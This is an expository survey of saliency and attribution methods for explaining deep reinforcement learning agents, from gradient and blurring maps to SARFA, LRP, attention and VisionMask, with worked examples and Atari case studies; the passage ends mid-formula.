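# Saliency and attribution methods for deep reinforcement learning, and what they leave out about sequential decisions

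## Deep reinforcement learning and the explainers it borrowed

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers have applied it to video games, robots, traffic lights and power grids. The resulting programs can perform very well, but nobody can tell from a network's numerical weights why it made a particular decision. From the mid-2010s, researchers tried to explain these decisions with tools that others had built for image classifiers and similar predictors. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides an output among the input features, giving each feature a number.

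Saliency and attribution methods run on a game-playing network with hardly any adaptation. Interpreting their results is harder, because the program makes thousands of decisions in a row and each one affects what comes next.

### States, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns and makes decisions, and everything outside it is the environment. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes their exchange as a series of time steps. At each step the agent receives a state, a description of its present situation, and selects an action. One step later it receives a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. A trajectory with a natural end, as in a game, is an episode.

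The theory usually assumes that the state has the Markov property, meaning that it contains everything about the past that affects the future. The chapter treats this as a requirement on how the state is defined, not on how the world behaves. If something from ten steps ago still matters, a good state has to include a record of it.

One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Searching is the best way to find cans, but it drains the battery, so it changes the state in which the robot makes its next choice.

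The agent's goal is to maximise its return, the sum of rewards from a given step onward. Usually later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Suppose the robot's battery is low. It could search successfully twice and then run out of power, for rewards of 1, 1 and −3. Or it could recharge first and then search successfully twice, for rewards of 0, 1 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the first course has a return of 1 + 0.9 − (0.81 × 3) = −0.53, and the second has a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Recharging first is better, although it earns nothing on the first step. With γ = 0.5, the two courses tie at 0.75, and with any smaller γ, searching first has the higher return.

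A policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each available action. A value function estimates the expected return under a given policy, meaning the return averaged over chance in both the environment and the policy. V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows the policy from state s. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s, even if the policy would have picked another action, and follows the policy afterwards.

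Both quantities depend on the policy as well as the state. For example, the low-battery state has a lower value for a robot that always searches than for one that recharges.

### Networks that stand in for policies and value functions

A robot with two charge levels needs only a small table of values. A video game has too many possible screens for that, and a table would have no values for screens the agent had never seen. The usual solution is a neural network, a function with adjustable weights that takes in the state and outputs numbers close to those the table would have held. It can produce values for unfamiliar screens because it generalises from similar ones. But a value network's output is an estimate, and may differ from the return the agent then collects.

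*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play seven Atari games from the pixels. Its input is the last four frames of the game, converted to greyscale and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. It uses several frames because a single one doesn't show, for example, which way the ball in Pong is moving. The network outputs an estimate of Q for each valid action, of which there are between 4 and 18 depending on the game. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring.

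Training adjusts the weights so that each estimate moves towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action with the highest estimate in the next state. Information about a distant reward therefore spreads back to the estimates for earlier states. A DQN's policy is to take the action with the largest Q-value, with no separate policy network, so the same numbers serve as predictions and as the basis for decisions.

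Actor-critic agents have an actor that outputs the policy and a critic that estimates value. In A3C, the version that Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues described in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a single network usually does both. The actor and critic share every layer except the last, where one output gives a probability for each action and another gives V. During training, if an action leads to more return than the critic estimated, the update makes that action more likely in that state, and if it leads to less, the update makes it less likely. After training, the actor's output alone determines which actions the agent takes.

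The choice of which output to explain matters for such agents. Blurring the ball on the screen may change an A3C agent's value estimate a good deal and its action probabilities very little. Similarly, in a DQN, a feature that raises every Q estimate by the same amount changes the agent's predicted return but not its choice of action.

### The setting for which supervised explainers were made

In supervised learning, a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a model that predicts a wine's quality from measurements such as acidity, pH and alcohol content. An explainer for this model takes a wine and its predicted score and computes how much each measurement contributed to that score. The result is an attribution, a number for each input feature that measures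 its contribution to a chosen output. If the input is an image and the numbers are shown as colours over it, the attribution is a saliency map.

Every attribution method makes a comparison, usually between the output with a feature present and the output with that feature hidden or altered. One family of saliency methods blurs a small patch of the image and measures how much the output changes. SHAP approximates Shapley values, which average a feature's marginal contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input.

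The wine model has some convenient properties that are easy to overlook. Its data are a fixed collection of bottles, which the usual theory treats as independent draws from one distribution. The right answers stay the same throughout training, and the model's predictions don't affect which bottle comes next.

None of this holds for an agent learning a game. Successive states are very similar, as Mnih and colleagues point out in the DQN paper, and the distribution of states shifts whenever the agent's behaviour does. If the agent estimates that moving left is best, samples from the left-hand side will dominate its training data. When its estimates change to favour moving right, the data will shift to the right too. The training targets also shift, since they depend on the network's own weights, and the reward for an action may arrive thousands of steps later.

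DQN addressed the first two problems by storing past experience in a memory and training on random samples from it, which made the data more like a classifier's training data. This helps only during training. When the finished agent plays, its policy still determines which states occur, so a can-collecting robot that always recharges in time will never run out of charge.

This affects the explainers directly, because many of them need typical inputs to fill in a hidden feature. For the wine model, these come from the data set. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that reinforcement learning has no natural equivalent of a training data set, so methods such as LIME may need adjustment. One can record the states an agent visits and use those, but they will be typical of that agent, and another policy in the same game would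 produce a different collection.

Researchers borrow explainers from supervised learning mainly because, at any single step, a deep reinforcement learning agent has the same form as a classifier. Its network takes in many features and outputs an action. Gajcin and Dusparic give this as the reason these explainers carry over so easily. The borrowing has been extensive. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Of these, 54 explain an action by the importance of state features, including 32 that use saliency maps, 13 that use SHAP and 3 that use LIME.

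Researchers also draw broader conclusions from an agent's saliency map than from a classifier's. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, note that researchers often use the maps as evidence about an agent's internal representations and its behaviour over many frames, whereas a classifier's map would show which pixels mattered to one label.

### Three questions for an attribution

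"Which features mattered?" is ambiguous for an agent in a way it is not for the wine model. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish the agent's behaviour, predictions about how it will fare, and the outcomes of that behaviour. A feature can therefore matter to the action, to the value estimate, or to the return that the agent actually obtains.

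Their example is a self-driving car that crosses a city using road signs. Each sign shows the direction and distance to the destination. The car follows the directions and ignores the distances. At the first junction the sign points right, so the car turns right, although a left turn would have led to the destination by a route of the same length.

Here the three questions have different answers. The direction on the sign influenced the car's action. The distance on the sign would influence an outside observer's estimate of how far the car still has to drive, even though the car ignores it. Nothing on this sign affects how far the car actually drives, because both routes are the same length. Someone who saw a large attribution for the sign and concluded that the car needs it to drive well would be mistaking an answer about the action for an answer about the return.

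The questions also differ in what it takes to answer them. To explain the action, one can hide a feature and measure how the policy output changes (or, in a DQN, how the gaps between the Q estimates change). To explain the value estimate, one can do the same with the critic's output. Both calculations use a network at one fixed time step, though they still need a source of inputs to replace the hidden feature.

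The return comes from the environment after a whole run of actions, not from any network, and a feature affects it only through how the agent uses that feature. Answering the third question therefore requires working out how the agent would act without the feature and what return it would then collect. The value estimate can't substitute for this, even though it estimates return, because hiding a feature from the critic changes only the estimate and not the behaviour it refers to. The earlier projects that Beechey and colleagues list in their 2023 paper applied SHAP to an agent's policy or its state-value function, so their scores concern actions or value estimates.

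### The complaint about sequence

Critics say the borrowed explainers neglect how decisions depend on one another over time. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that a saliency map explains an action by the current state alone and leaves out the agent's plan, its current goal and outside events. In one of their examples, an agent has to pick up a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour. It may step to the right because of a blue key it picked up earlier or a lock it will reach much later. The can-collecting robot's best action likewise depends on the discount factor, which can never receive a score because it is not a feature of the state. Saulières counts only 13 works that explain a sequence of interactions, against 90 for single actions and 176 for whole policies, and suspects that research on explaining classifiers influenced this imbalance. The count may exaggerate the neglect, since the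 policy group includes summaries made of state-action sequences and some of the 90 explain an action by its expected consequences. The borrowed tools can also capture some information about the past and future. If the state has the Markov property, it must contain a record of the blue key, which an attribution can pick up, and a value estimate is already a forecast of the future. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents supervised techniques and methods that use the sequence as directions the field can pursue together. The critics therefore need evidence that attributions for single decisions miss causes of behaviour or mislead the people who read them, and that methods which take in more of the trajectory do better.

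## How saliency maps of an agent's network are computed

A saliency map of an agent usually covers one frame of a game. Methods for computing these maps differ in which output they explain, what they substitute for any part of the frame they hide, and how they convert a change in the output into a score. As a result, two maps of the same agent on the same frame can highlight different objects.

### Gradients

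Early saliency maps of deep reinforcement learning agents used Jacobian saliency, a technique from image classification. It scores each pixel by its gradient, the rate at which an output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the value estimate by 0.003, the gradient is 0.3. The method takes little compute because one backward pass through the network produces the gradients for every pixel.

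Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew such maps for a Q-network with two branches. One branch estimates V(s). The other estimates the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. They computed a map for each branch:

|∇ₛ V(s)| and |∇ₛ A(s, a\*)|

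Here a\* is the action with the highest advantage. The absolute value removes the sign, so a bright pixel may raise or lower the output.

Separating the two branches makes sense because V can be much larger than the differences between actions. In the submarine game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found that the average state value was about 15, while the best action's Q-value exceeded the second best by only 0.04 on average. An object that shifts every Q-value by 1% of the state value moves them all by 0.15, nearly four times the average gap. A gradient map of Q would show this object as important, even though it doesn't change which action the agent chooses.

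Gradient maps are computed without hiding any part of the input, so they need no replacement for missing pixels. But they require access to the inside of a differentiable network. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explain Your Move* that this rules out programs such as the chess engine Stockfish.

A deeper problem is that a gradient treats each pixel as if it could change independently. The change that raises an output fastest may be a faint speckle across the whole screen, which the game would never display. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, argue that following the gradient tends to move an image off the manifold of realistic images, the set of images that could plausibly occur. The gradient still correctly measures the network's local sensitivity, but possibly to changes that never happen in play.

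### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues instead visibly alter a small part of the frame and measure how the network's outputs change. Their agents are A3C networks with an LSTM, a memory layer that carries information from earlier frames. Each frame is an 80 by 80 greyscale image with brightness values from 0 to 1.

The method starts with a blurred copy of the whole frame, A(I), made with a Gaussian blur three pixels wide (σ = 3). It then builds a mask M centred on the pixel (i, j) under test. The mask is a two-dimensional Gaussian with a variance of 25, so its standard deviation is five pixels. If it peaks at 1, its value is about 0.61 at a distance of five pixels and 0.14 at ten. The mask controls how much of the blurred copy goes into the altered frame:

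Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A(I) ⊙ M

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Suppose a pixel on the ball has brightness 1.0 in the original and 0.2 in the blurred copy. If the mask is 0.6 there, the new brightness is (1.0 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.52. The resulting frame is blurred around (i, j) and almost unchanged elsewhere.

Greydanus and colleagues interpret the blur as added uncertainty about location. Blurring the ball in Pong leaves its general area visible but makes its exact position less clear. They chose blurring over a grey square because the square, though simpler, adds edges and colours. In an image classifier, for example, a grey square might raise the network's confidence that the picture contains an elephant.

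The network then processes the altered frame. The method changes only the current frame and leaves the earlier ones as they were, which limits what it can detect about the past. It computes separate scores for the actor and the critic:

S_π(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

S_V(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

I′ is the altered input. π_u is the list of logits, the raw numbers (one per action) that the softmax function converts into action probabilities. The double bars with the exponent mean squaring each logit's change and adding up the results.

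Testing all 6,400 pixels would be slow, so Greydanus and colleagues test one point in every five along each axis. That gives a 16 by 16 grid, or 256 perturbed passes per frame, plus one pass on the original. A video of 2,000 frames therefore takes 512,000 perturbed passes. Each perturbed pass gives one score for the actor and one for the critic, since they share a network. The researchers then enlarge the two grids of scores to the size of the game screen and overlay them on it, usually with the actor in blue and the critic in red.

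Saliency maps take much longer to compute on finer grids. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) reports timings for a version of the method on DQN agents. Each map took 0.31 seconds with blurring circles ten pixels in radius, 5.79 seconds with a radius of two, and 22.84 seconds with a radius of one.

Squaring the change removes its sign, so a high score for the region around a ghost doesn't indicate whether the ghost made the chosen action more or less likely. Squaring also exaggerates contrast, since a change twice as large gets four times the score. Blurring a patch of uniform colour leaves it unchanged, so a large empty area always scores zero. An agent may well move into a gap because it is empty, but this method cannot highlight the gap.

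Greydanus and colleagues also tried a rough measure of how much the agent's memory affects its policy. They shrank the LSTM's stored vector by 1% and measured how much the policy output changed. This gives one number per frame instead of a map, because the vector's entries do not correspond to places on the screen.

### What a change in logits means

An invented example shows how the actor's score works. An agent has three actions, with logits of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. After a blur over the ball, they become 1.2, 0.9 and −1.0. The changes are 0.8, 0.4 and 0 in size, so the score is

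½ (0.64 + 0.16 + 0) = 0.40

Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. This gives the first action a probability of 0.79 before the blur and 0.54 after it, so the ball matters to the policy here.

Suppose that blurring another region adds 1 to all three original logits, making them 3.0, 1.5 and 0.0. The score is ½ (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, almost four times as high. But the action probabilities do not change, because adding 1 to every logit multiplies each term in the softmax by e, and the factor cancels. A map of these scores would show the second region as much more important than the ball, although blurring that region has no effect on what the agent does.

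One remedy is to compare probabilities instead of logits, as Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) did when they applied the same blurring test to their own agents in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*. With their formula, the ball scores about 0.056 and the second region scores 0.

Greydanus and colleagues preferred logits because they gave sharper maps. A likely reason is that probabilities barely change when an agent is nearly certain. If the logits go from (10, 0, 0) to (7, 0, 0), the first action's probability falls only from 0.9999 to 0.998. The saliency score is 4.5 when computed from logits, but about 0.000002 when computed from probabilities. Logits can therefore show a weakening preference that has not yet affected behaviour, although probabilities follow behaviour more closely.

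A DQN outputs Q-values instead of logits. Huber and colleagues complain that users of saliency maps often ignore that Q-values serve both as predictions and as the basis for decisions. For instance, the on-screen points total may get a high saliency score because it changes the value of the whole situation, even if it doesn't affect the choice between left and right.

### Masking whole objects

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, considered pixel maps too vague for people to use. In a gradient map of Ms. Pac-Man, one could make out the general area that influenced the agent but not which objects were responsible. They therefore scored whole objects. Their program slides a small picture of each object type across the screen until it finds a match, a technique called template matching. It then paints over the object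 with the background colour and runs the network again. The score for an object is

w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

where a is the action the agent chose and sₒ is the frame without the object. Suppose moving right has a Q-value of 12, which rises to 15 when a ghost disappears and falls to 10 when a cherry disappears. The ghost scores −3 and the cherry scores +2. Unlike the blurring method, this one keeps the sign, and Iyer and colleagues call objects with positive scores "good" and those with negative scores "bad".

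These labels describe the predicted return from the chosen action, not why the agent chose it. If removing the ghost added 3 to the Q-value of every direction, the ghost would still score −3, even though removing it would not change which direction had the highest Q-value.

The method takes little computation. Iyer and colleagues count two passes through the network for each object, but one could compute the unmasked Q-value once and reuse it, so ten objects would need eleven passes. Supplying the templates and the background colour is harder. It is feasible in an old video game with a fixed set of sprites, but would be much more difficult with camera images.

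### SARFA: effects specific to the chosen action

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to explain only the chosen action. They illustrate the need for it with a chess position in which Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, trapping Black's queen and rook. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it greatly lowers the value of every move, so the methods of Greydanus and Iyer both give it a high saliency score.

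SARFA begins by converting Q-values into relative preferences with a softmax. If â is the chosen action, its share is

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The method hides a feature, which turns state s into s′, and computes the drop in this share:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Puri and colleagues call this specificity. A feature that changes all Q-values by the same amount, as White's queen roughly does, has a Δp of zero.

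They also want to discount features that mainly affect other actions. In the chess position, removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move more attractive without changing the value of the move to b6. To detect this, SARFA leaves out â and computes a second softmax, P_rem, over the remaining actions. It compares P_rem before and after the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

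D_KL = Σ P_rem(s′, a) log [P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a)], summed over a ≠ â

K = 1 / (1 + D_KL)

K measures relevance. It equals 1 if the other actions keep their relative preferences and approaches 0 as these change more. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low if either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose the numbers in the earlier example are Q-values, so that hiding the ball changes them from (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) to (1.2, 0.9, −1.0). Then Δp is 0.25, K is 0.99 and the score is 0.39, which is close to the 0.40 from the logit formula only by coincidence. The region that added 1 to every value now scores 0.

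The relevance term is less convincing. Suppose that removing an invented feature like the pawn changes the same Q-values from (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) to (2.0, 2.5, −1.0). The chosen action's value is unchanged, so by Puri and colleagues' definition the feature should score low. But Δp is 0.42, K falls only to 0.90, and the score is 0.57, higher than the ball's. A larger shift among the other actions would reduce K further. Such a feature also may not deserve a low score. The agent would switch to the second action if the feature were hidden, so its presence is part of the reason the agent chose the first.

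Softmax also makes the scores depend on the scale of the rewards. With Seaquest's typical gap of 0.04, softmax would give the best action a probability only 4% larger than the runner-up's. Hiding something could then reverse the agent's choice and still produce a tiny Δp.

SARFA needs only Q-values, so it can explain programs that are not neural networks. In chess and Go, it removes one piece at a time and skips removals that would make the position illegal, such as removing a king. For each chess position it explains, it therefore queries the program on at most 30 altered positions, though each query may involve a search. In Atari games, it uses Greydanus and colleagues' blur, with a similar amount of computation.

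Puri and colleagues list several limitations of SARFA. Removing chess pieces can't show the importance of an empty square, and an altered state may never occur in play, such as Pong without a paddle. SARFA also scores each feature independently, so it doesn't capture how features depend on each other.

### Hiding several parts at once

If two objects give an agent the same information, hiding either one alone may change nothing, in which case both score zero. Some methods built for image classifiers deal with this by hiding random combinations. Huber and colleagues tested two of these methods, RISE and LIME, on DQN agents, along with an older method, Occlusion Sensitivity.

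Occlusion Sensitivity moves a square, usually a black one, across the frame and records how far the chosen action's Q-value drops. In effect, it is Iyer and colleagues' score with squares in place of objects. Black works well in many Atari games because their backgrounds are nearly black, but elsewhere a black square could resemble an object.

RISE generates thousands of random masks, each of which keeps some parts of the frame and darkens the rest. A pixel's score is the average of the chosen action's Q-value over all the masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was:

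S(λ) = (1 / pN) Σᵢ q(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ)

λ is the pixel, N is the number of masks, p is the probability that a cell of a mask is visible, and q is the Q-value. A pixel scores highly if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible. Some masks will hide both of the redundant objects, and those masks lower the average for the rest of the frame. The method needs many passes through the network. In Huber and colleagues' tests, a map with 3,000 masks took about five seconds.

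LIME first divides the frame into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. It then blacks out random combinations of patches to make altered copies of the frame, and uses the weights in its linear model as the patches' scores. Every pixel in a patch gets the same score, so the map depends heavily on how LIME divides the frame. The slowest setting that Huber and colleagues tried took more than 33 seconds per map.

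### Passing relevance back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from an output without altering the frame. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (2024) describes the basic rule, in which each layer receives relevance scores from the layer after it and distributes them among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. To explain an action, LRP starts with that action's output and repeats this process down to the pixels.

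Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and two inputs, which contributed 3 and 1 to its activation. Dividing the relevance in proportion to these contributions gives the inputs 0.75 and 0.25. If a third input contributed −3, the total would be only 1, and the shares would be 3, 1 and −3. These still add up to 1, but two of them are three times the size of the relevance being divided. The shares can become enormous when positive and negative contributions almost cancel.

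The αβ rule avoids this by distributing positive and negative contributions separately. It multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative ones by β, with α − β = 1 to preserve the total. With α = 2 and β = 1, the three inputs get 1.5, 0.5 and −1. With α = 1 and β = 0, they get 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the map leaves out evidence against the action.

LRP takes about as much computation as a gradient map, one forward pass and one backward pass. The user doesn't have to decide what to put in place of hidden pixels, but does need access to the network's weights and internal activations, and has to choose a rule. Different rules produce different maps for the same network and frame, and nothing in the agent's behaviour determines which rule is right.

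### Attention built into the agent

The methods so far explain an agent that already exists. Mott and colleagues changed the agent itself, so that its network produces maps as part of making a decision. Their network converts each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Every cell has a key, a list of numbers used for matching, and a value, a list of numbers that carries content. (This "value" has nothing to do with the value function.) A memory layer issues four queries, based on its state at the previous time step. The network compares each query q with the key at every cell and converts the matches into weights that add up to 1:

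Aᵢⱼ = exp(q · Kᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(q · K)

It then multiplies the cells' values by these weights and adds them up to form an answer. Only the four answers carry information from the current frame to the part of the network that chooses actions. If a cell's weight is almost zero, hardly any of its content gets through. The saliency map is the grid of weights laid over the screen, with one map for each query.

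The attention weights are part of the agent's calculation, so a map of them is stronger evidence than a guess about where the agent's information comes from. When Mott and colleagues deleted all weights below a tenth of the largest one in four games, the agents played about as well as before. But a high weight shows only that a cell's content entered the answer, and later layers may make little use of it. The answers also feed both the policy and the value estimate, so a map isn't specific to either output. Mott and colleagues had to use the blurring test to find out which queries affected which output.

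The maps are also less precise than they look. Each cell covers about eight screen pixels in each direction, but the first layers combine information from an area 20 pixels wide. A recurrent layer then mixes in neighbouring cells and earlier frames. A bright cell over a ghost may therefore carry information about something next to the ghost or where the ghost was a moment ago.

The maps require no extra computation once the agent is running, but getting them requires training a new agent, whose strategy may differ from that of the agent one wanted to explain. Over 57 Atari games, Mott and colleagues' attention agent had a median score of 407% of human performance, against 284% for a standard network without attention. Results varied widely between games, and in Battle Zone the attention agent scored 2% against the standard network's 152%.

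Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, made a smaller change by inserting an attention module between the image-processing layers and the decision layers of a standard Atari network. The module uses the current frame to compute a weight for each position, then multiplies the features at that position by the weight. The weights do not have to add up to 1, because the agents performed worse when the weights were normalised. In Seaquest, for instance, normalisation reduced the average score from 2,440 to 1,161.

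Nikulin and colleagues draw the map by colouring the whole area of the screen that feeds into each position, with an intensity proportional to the position's weight. In the standard network this area is 36 pixels wide on an 84-pixel frame, so the maps are blurry. The module adds 9% more parameters, and agents with it scored about as well as the originals or better. A second version with smaller areas gave crisper maps but lower scores. Like Mott and colleagues' maps, these maps apply to everything the network computes after the module, not to one chosen action.

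### Training a second network to draw the mask

The most elaborate of these methods, VisionMask, trains a separate network to produce the maps. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a response to a weakness of methods that alter one patch at a time. Those methods never test the highlighted parts of a frame together, so an agent shown only those parts may not choose the same action as it did for the full frame. VisionMask looks for a set of pixels that is enough to reproduce the choice.

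The researchers first record the states that a trained agent visits and the actions it takes. They then train a mask generator, based on an image-segmentation network called DeepLabv3, while keeping the agent's weights fixed. For each frame the generator outputs one map per available action, with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The map mᵢ for action i produces two altered frames:

sᵢ = s ⊙ mᵢ + r ⊙ (1 − mᵢ)

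s̃ᵢ = s ⊙ (1 − mᵢ) + r ⊙ mᵢ

One keeps the highlighted pixels, and the other keeps everything else. The replacement r is the game's background, which worked better in experiments than the alternatives.

The agent processes these frames, and its outputs determine how the generator's weights should change. The training objective has several parts:

- With only the pixels highlighted for the chosen action visible, the agent should prefer that action to all others.
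- The chosen action's logit should be higher under its own map than under the maps for other actions. This is the contrast to which the paper's subtitle refers. It pushes the generator to find what distinguishes a jump from a step to the right, and not just what is important in general.
- With the highlighted pixels hidden, the agent should have no preference, so its action probabilities should be as equal as possible.
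- The average value of each map should be close to a preset number. Without this condition, the generator could satisfy the others by highlighting the entire frame.

The last condition means that the researchers partly decide how much is highlighted. If an agent needs a single object in one frame and half the screen in another, training still pushes the generator to highlight similar amounts in both. It may also be impossible to make the probabilities equal, because many agents could have a default action for an empty screen, and no mask would remove it.

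VisionMask explains the policy output. Most of its computation happens before the first map, since each agent needs its own generator and training sends gradients through the agent's network. An agent with three actions requires six altered frames for every training state. Once trained, the generator produces all the maps for a new frame in one pass, without querying the agent. This is fast, but the maps are no longer checked against the agent's response to the frame. In a situation unlike those in the training data, the map is the generator's prediction of which pixels would be enough, and testing that prediction requires running the agent on the masked frame.

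## What researchers have read from saliency maps of agents

When researchers write that an agent is aiming at an alien or digging a tunnel, they have inferred this from watching many saliency maps, which contain only scores. Each map concerns the network's output on one frame, whereas a strategy extends over many frames and implies something about how the agent would act if the game went differently. Watching maps can suggest a strategy and reveal changes in what the network is sensitive to, within a game or over training. It can't establish that a highlighted object causes the agent's behaviour over a stretch of play, or reveal the agent's intentions, if it has any.

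### Strategies in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout

The best-known readings come from Greydanus and colleagues, who trained recurrent A3C agents for 40 million frames each. Their agents for Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout all played well above human level. The researchers made saliency videos of three episodes, 2,000 frames each, and noted whatever strategies and features stood out, with no set criterion for when a map supported a strategy.

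The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. From ordinary video, Greydanus and colleagues thought that the agent lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But in the saliency maps, almost nothing except the agent's own paddle was salient as the ball approached, not even the ball. After the kill shot, only the ball was salient. The researchers concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent and was exploiting the game's determinism. The ball and the opponent move predictably, so a precise series of actions wins the point.

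The same maps could also come from an agent that follows the ball closely. The method blurs only the current frame, so the agent's LSTM may still hold the ball's position and direction, in which case blurring the ball would change little. Deflecting the ball in mid-flight would help separate the two explanations, because an agent with a memorised routine would miss it.

Greydanus and colleagues couldn't tell from video whether a Space Invaders agent sprayed shots at dense groups of aliens or picked individual targets. In the saliency maps, the actor's saliency settled on one alien while the critic's was still on another that the agent had just destroyed. The agent then fired, and the critic's saliency moved to the new target. The researchers read this as aiming, followed by anticipation of a reward. Separate maps for the actor and critic showed this sequence, which ordinary video could not.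 However, a policy that fires whenever an alien is in line with the ship might also be sensitive to that alien. Calling the behavior aiming implies that the ship would have gone elsewhere if the alien had been elsewhere.

Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel by sending the ball at one part of the brick wall until it breaks through. The ball then bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall and scores quickly. The agent seemed to enter a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, although the researchers had expected likely tunnel sites to become salient early and stay that way. In their example, the critic's map showed little activity at first. Twenty frames later the far left of the wall was salient, and it stayed salient for the next 70 frames. A series of maps is good evidence about this kind of timing, but these were the critic's maps, so they show when the predicted return became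 sensitive to that part of the wall. They don't show whether the agent was steering the ball there, which Atrey, Clary and Jensen later tested by changing the game.

### Half-trained and unsuccessful agents

Greydanus and colleagues also saved a version of each agent every ten million frames of training. They computed maps for these versions on frames from games that the fully trained agents had played, so the choice of frames didn't depend on the version being studied. But an early version would seldom have reached such positions itself, so its maps partly show how it responds to unfamiliar screens.

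Early in training, the saliency maps for Breakout and Space Invaders were diffuse. With more training, the Breakout actor's saliency moved to the ball and paddle, and the critic's to the upper left corner, near the tunnel. Half-trained Space Invaders agents had high saliency on the shield in front of the ship, which the researchers took as a sign that the agents were firing upwards without aiming. In Pong, saliency shifted slightly towards the ball. This is weak evidence against the idea that the fully trained agent hardly needs the ball, although the ball may matter more at some moments than at others.

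The A3C agents never surpassed human players in Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro, and the researchers used saliency maps to look for the reason. For several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents, the maps highlighted the corridors, whose appearance changes as Pac-Man eats the dots, but not the ghosts or Pac-Man. The researchers suggested that the agents were using the corridors as a proxy for their own position. This led them to examine the rewards, and they noticed that an agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it. In Frostbite, where the player leaps between platforms, the maps highlighted the goal at the top of the screen but not the next platform. In Enduro, a racing game, they highlighted the distant mountains but not a nearby car.

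The Ms. Pac-Man case is a good use of observation because an odd saliency map led the researchers to notice that the reward lacked a penalty, which anyone can check. The map doesn't prove that the missing penalty caused the poor play. To test that, one could add a penalty, retrain the agent, and see whether the ghosts become salient and the score rises.

These diagnoses also depend on knowing beforehand how well each agent plays, because the saliency scores alone don't distinguish a precise winning routine from a defect. Researchers interpreted the Pong agent's low saliency on the ball as evidence of such a routine, but the Ms. Pac-Man agent's low saliency on the ghosts as evidence of a defect.

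### Measuring attribution throughout training

Researchers can also make a pattern look clearer than it is by choosing which frames and agents to show. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, compares maps at several stages of training for just two kinds of agent, selected for their "clear contrast". Such maps illustrate a difference but can't show how common it is.

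Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, computed an "h-profile" instead of viewing selected frames. It gives each object in a game a score, averaged over a fixed set of 50 frames. They call the scores "attention", but the scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and the networks have no attention layer.

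The calculation has two stages. LRP first assigns relevance to the neurons in the network's last hidden layer, and the researchers keep the smallest group that accounts for at least 90% of the total. They then run LRP again from each of these neurons down to the pixels and add up the relevance that falls on each object:

h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

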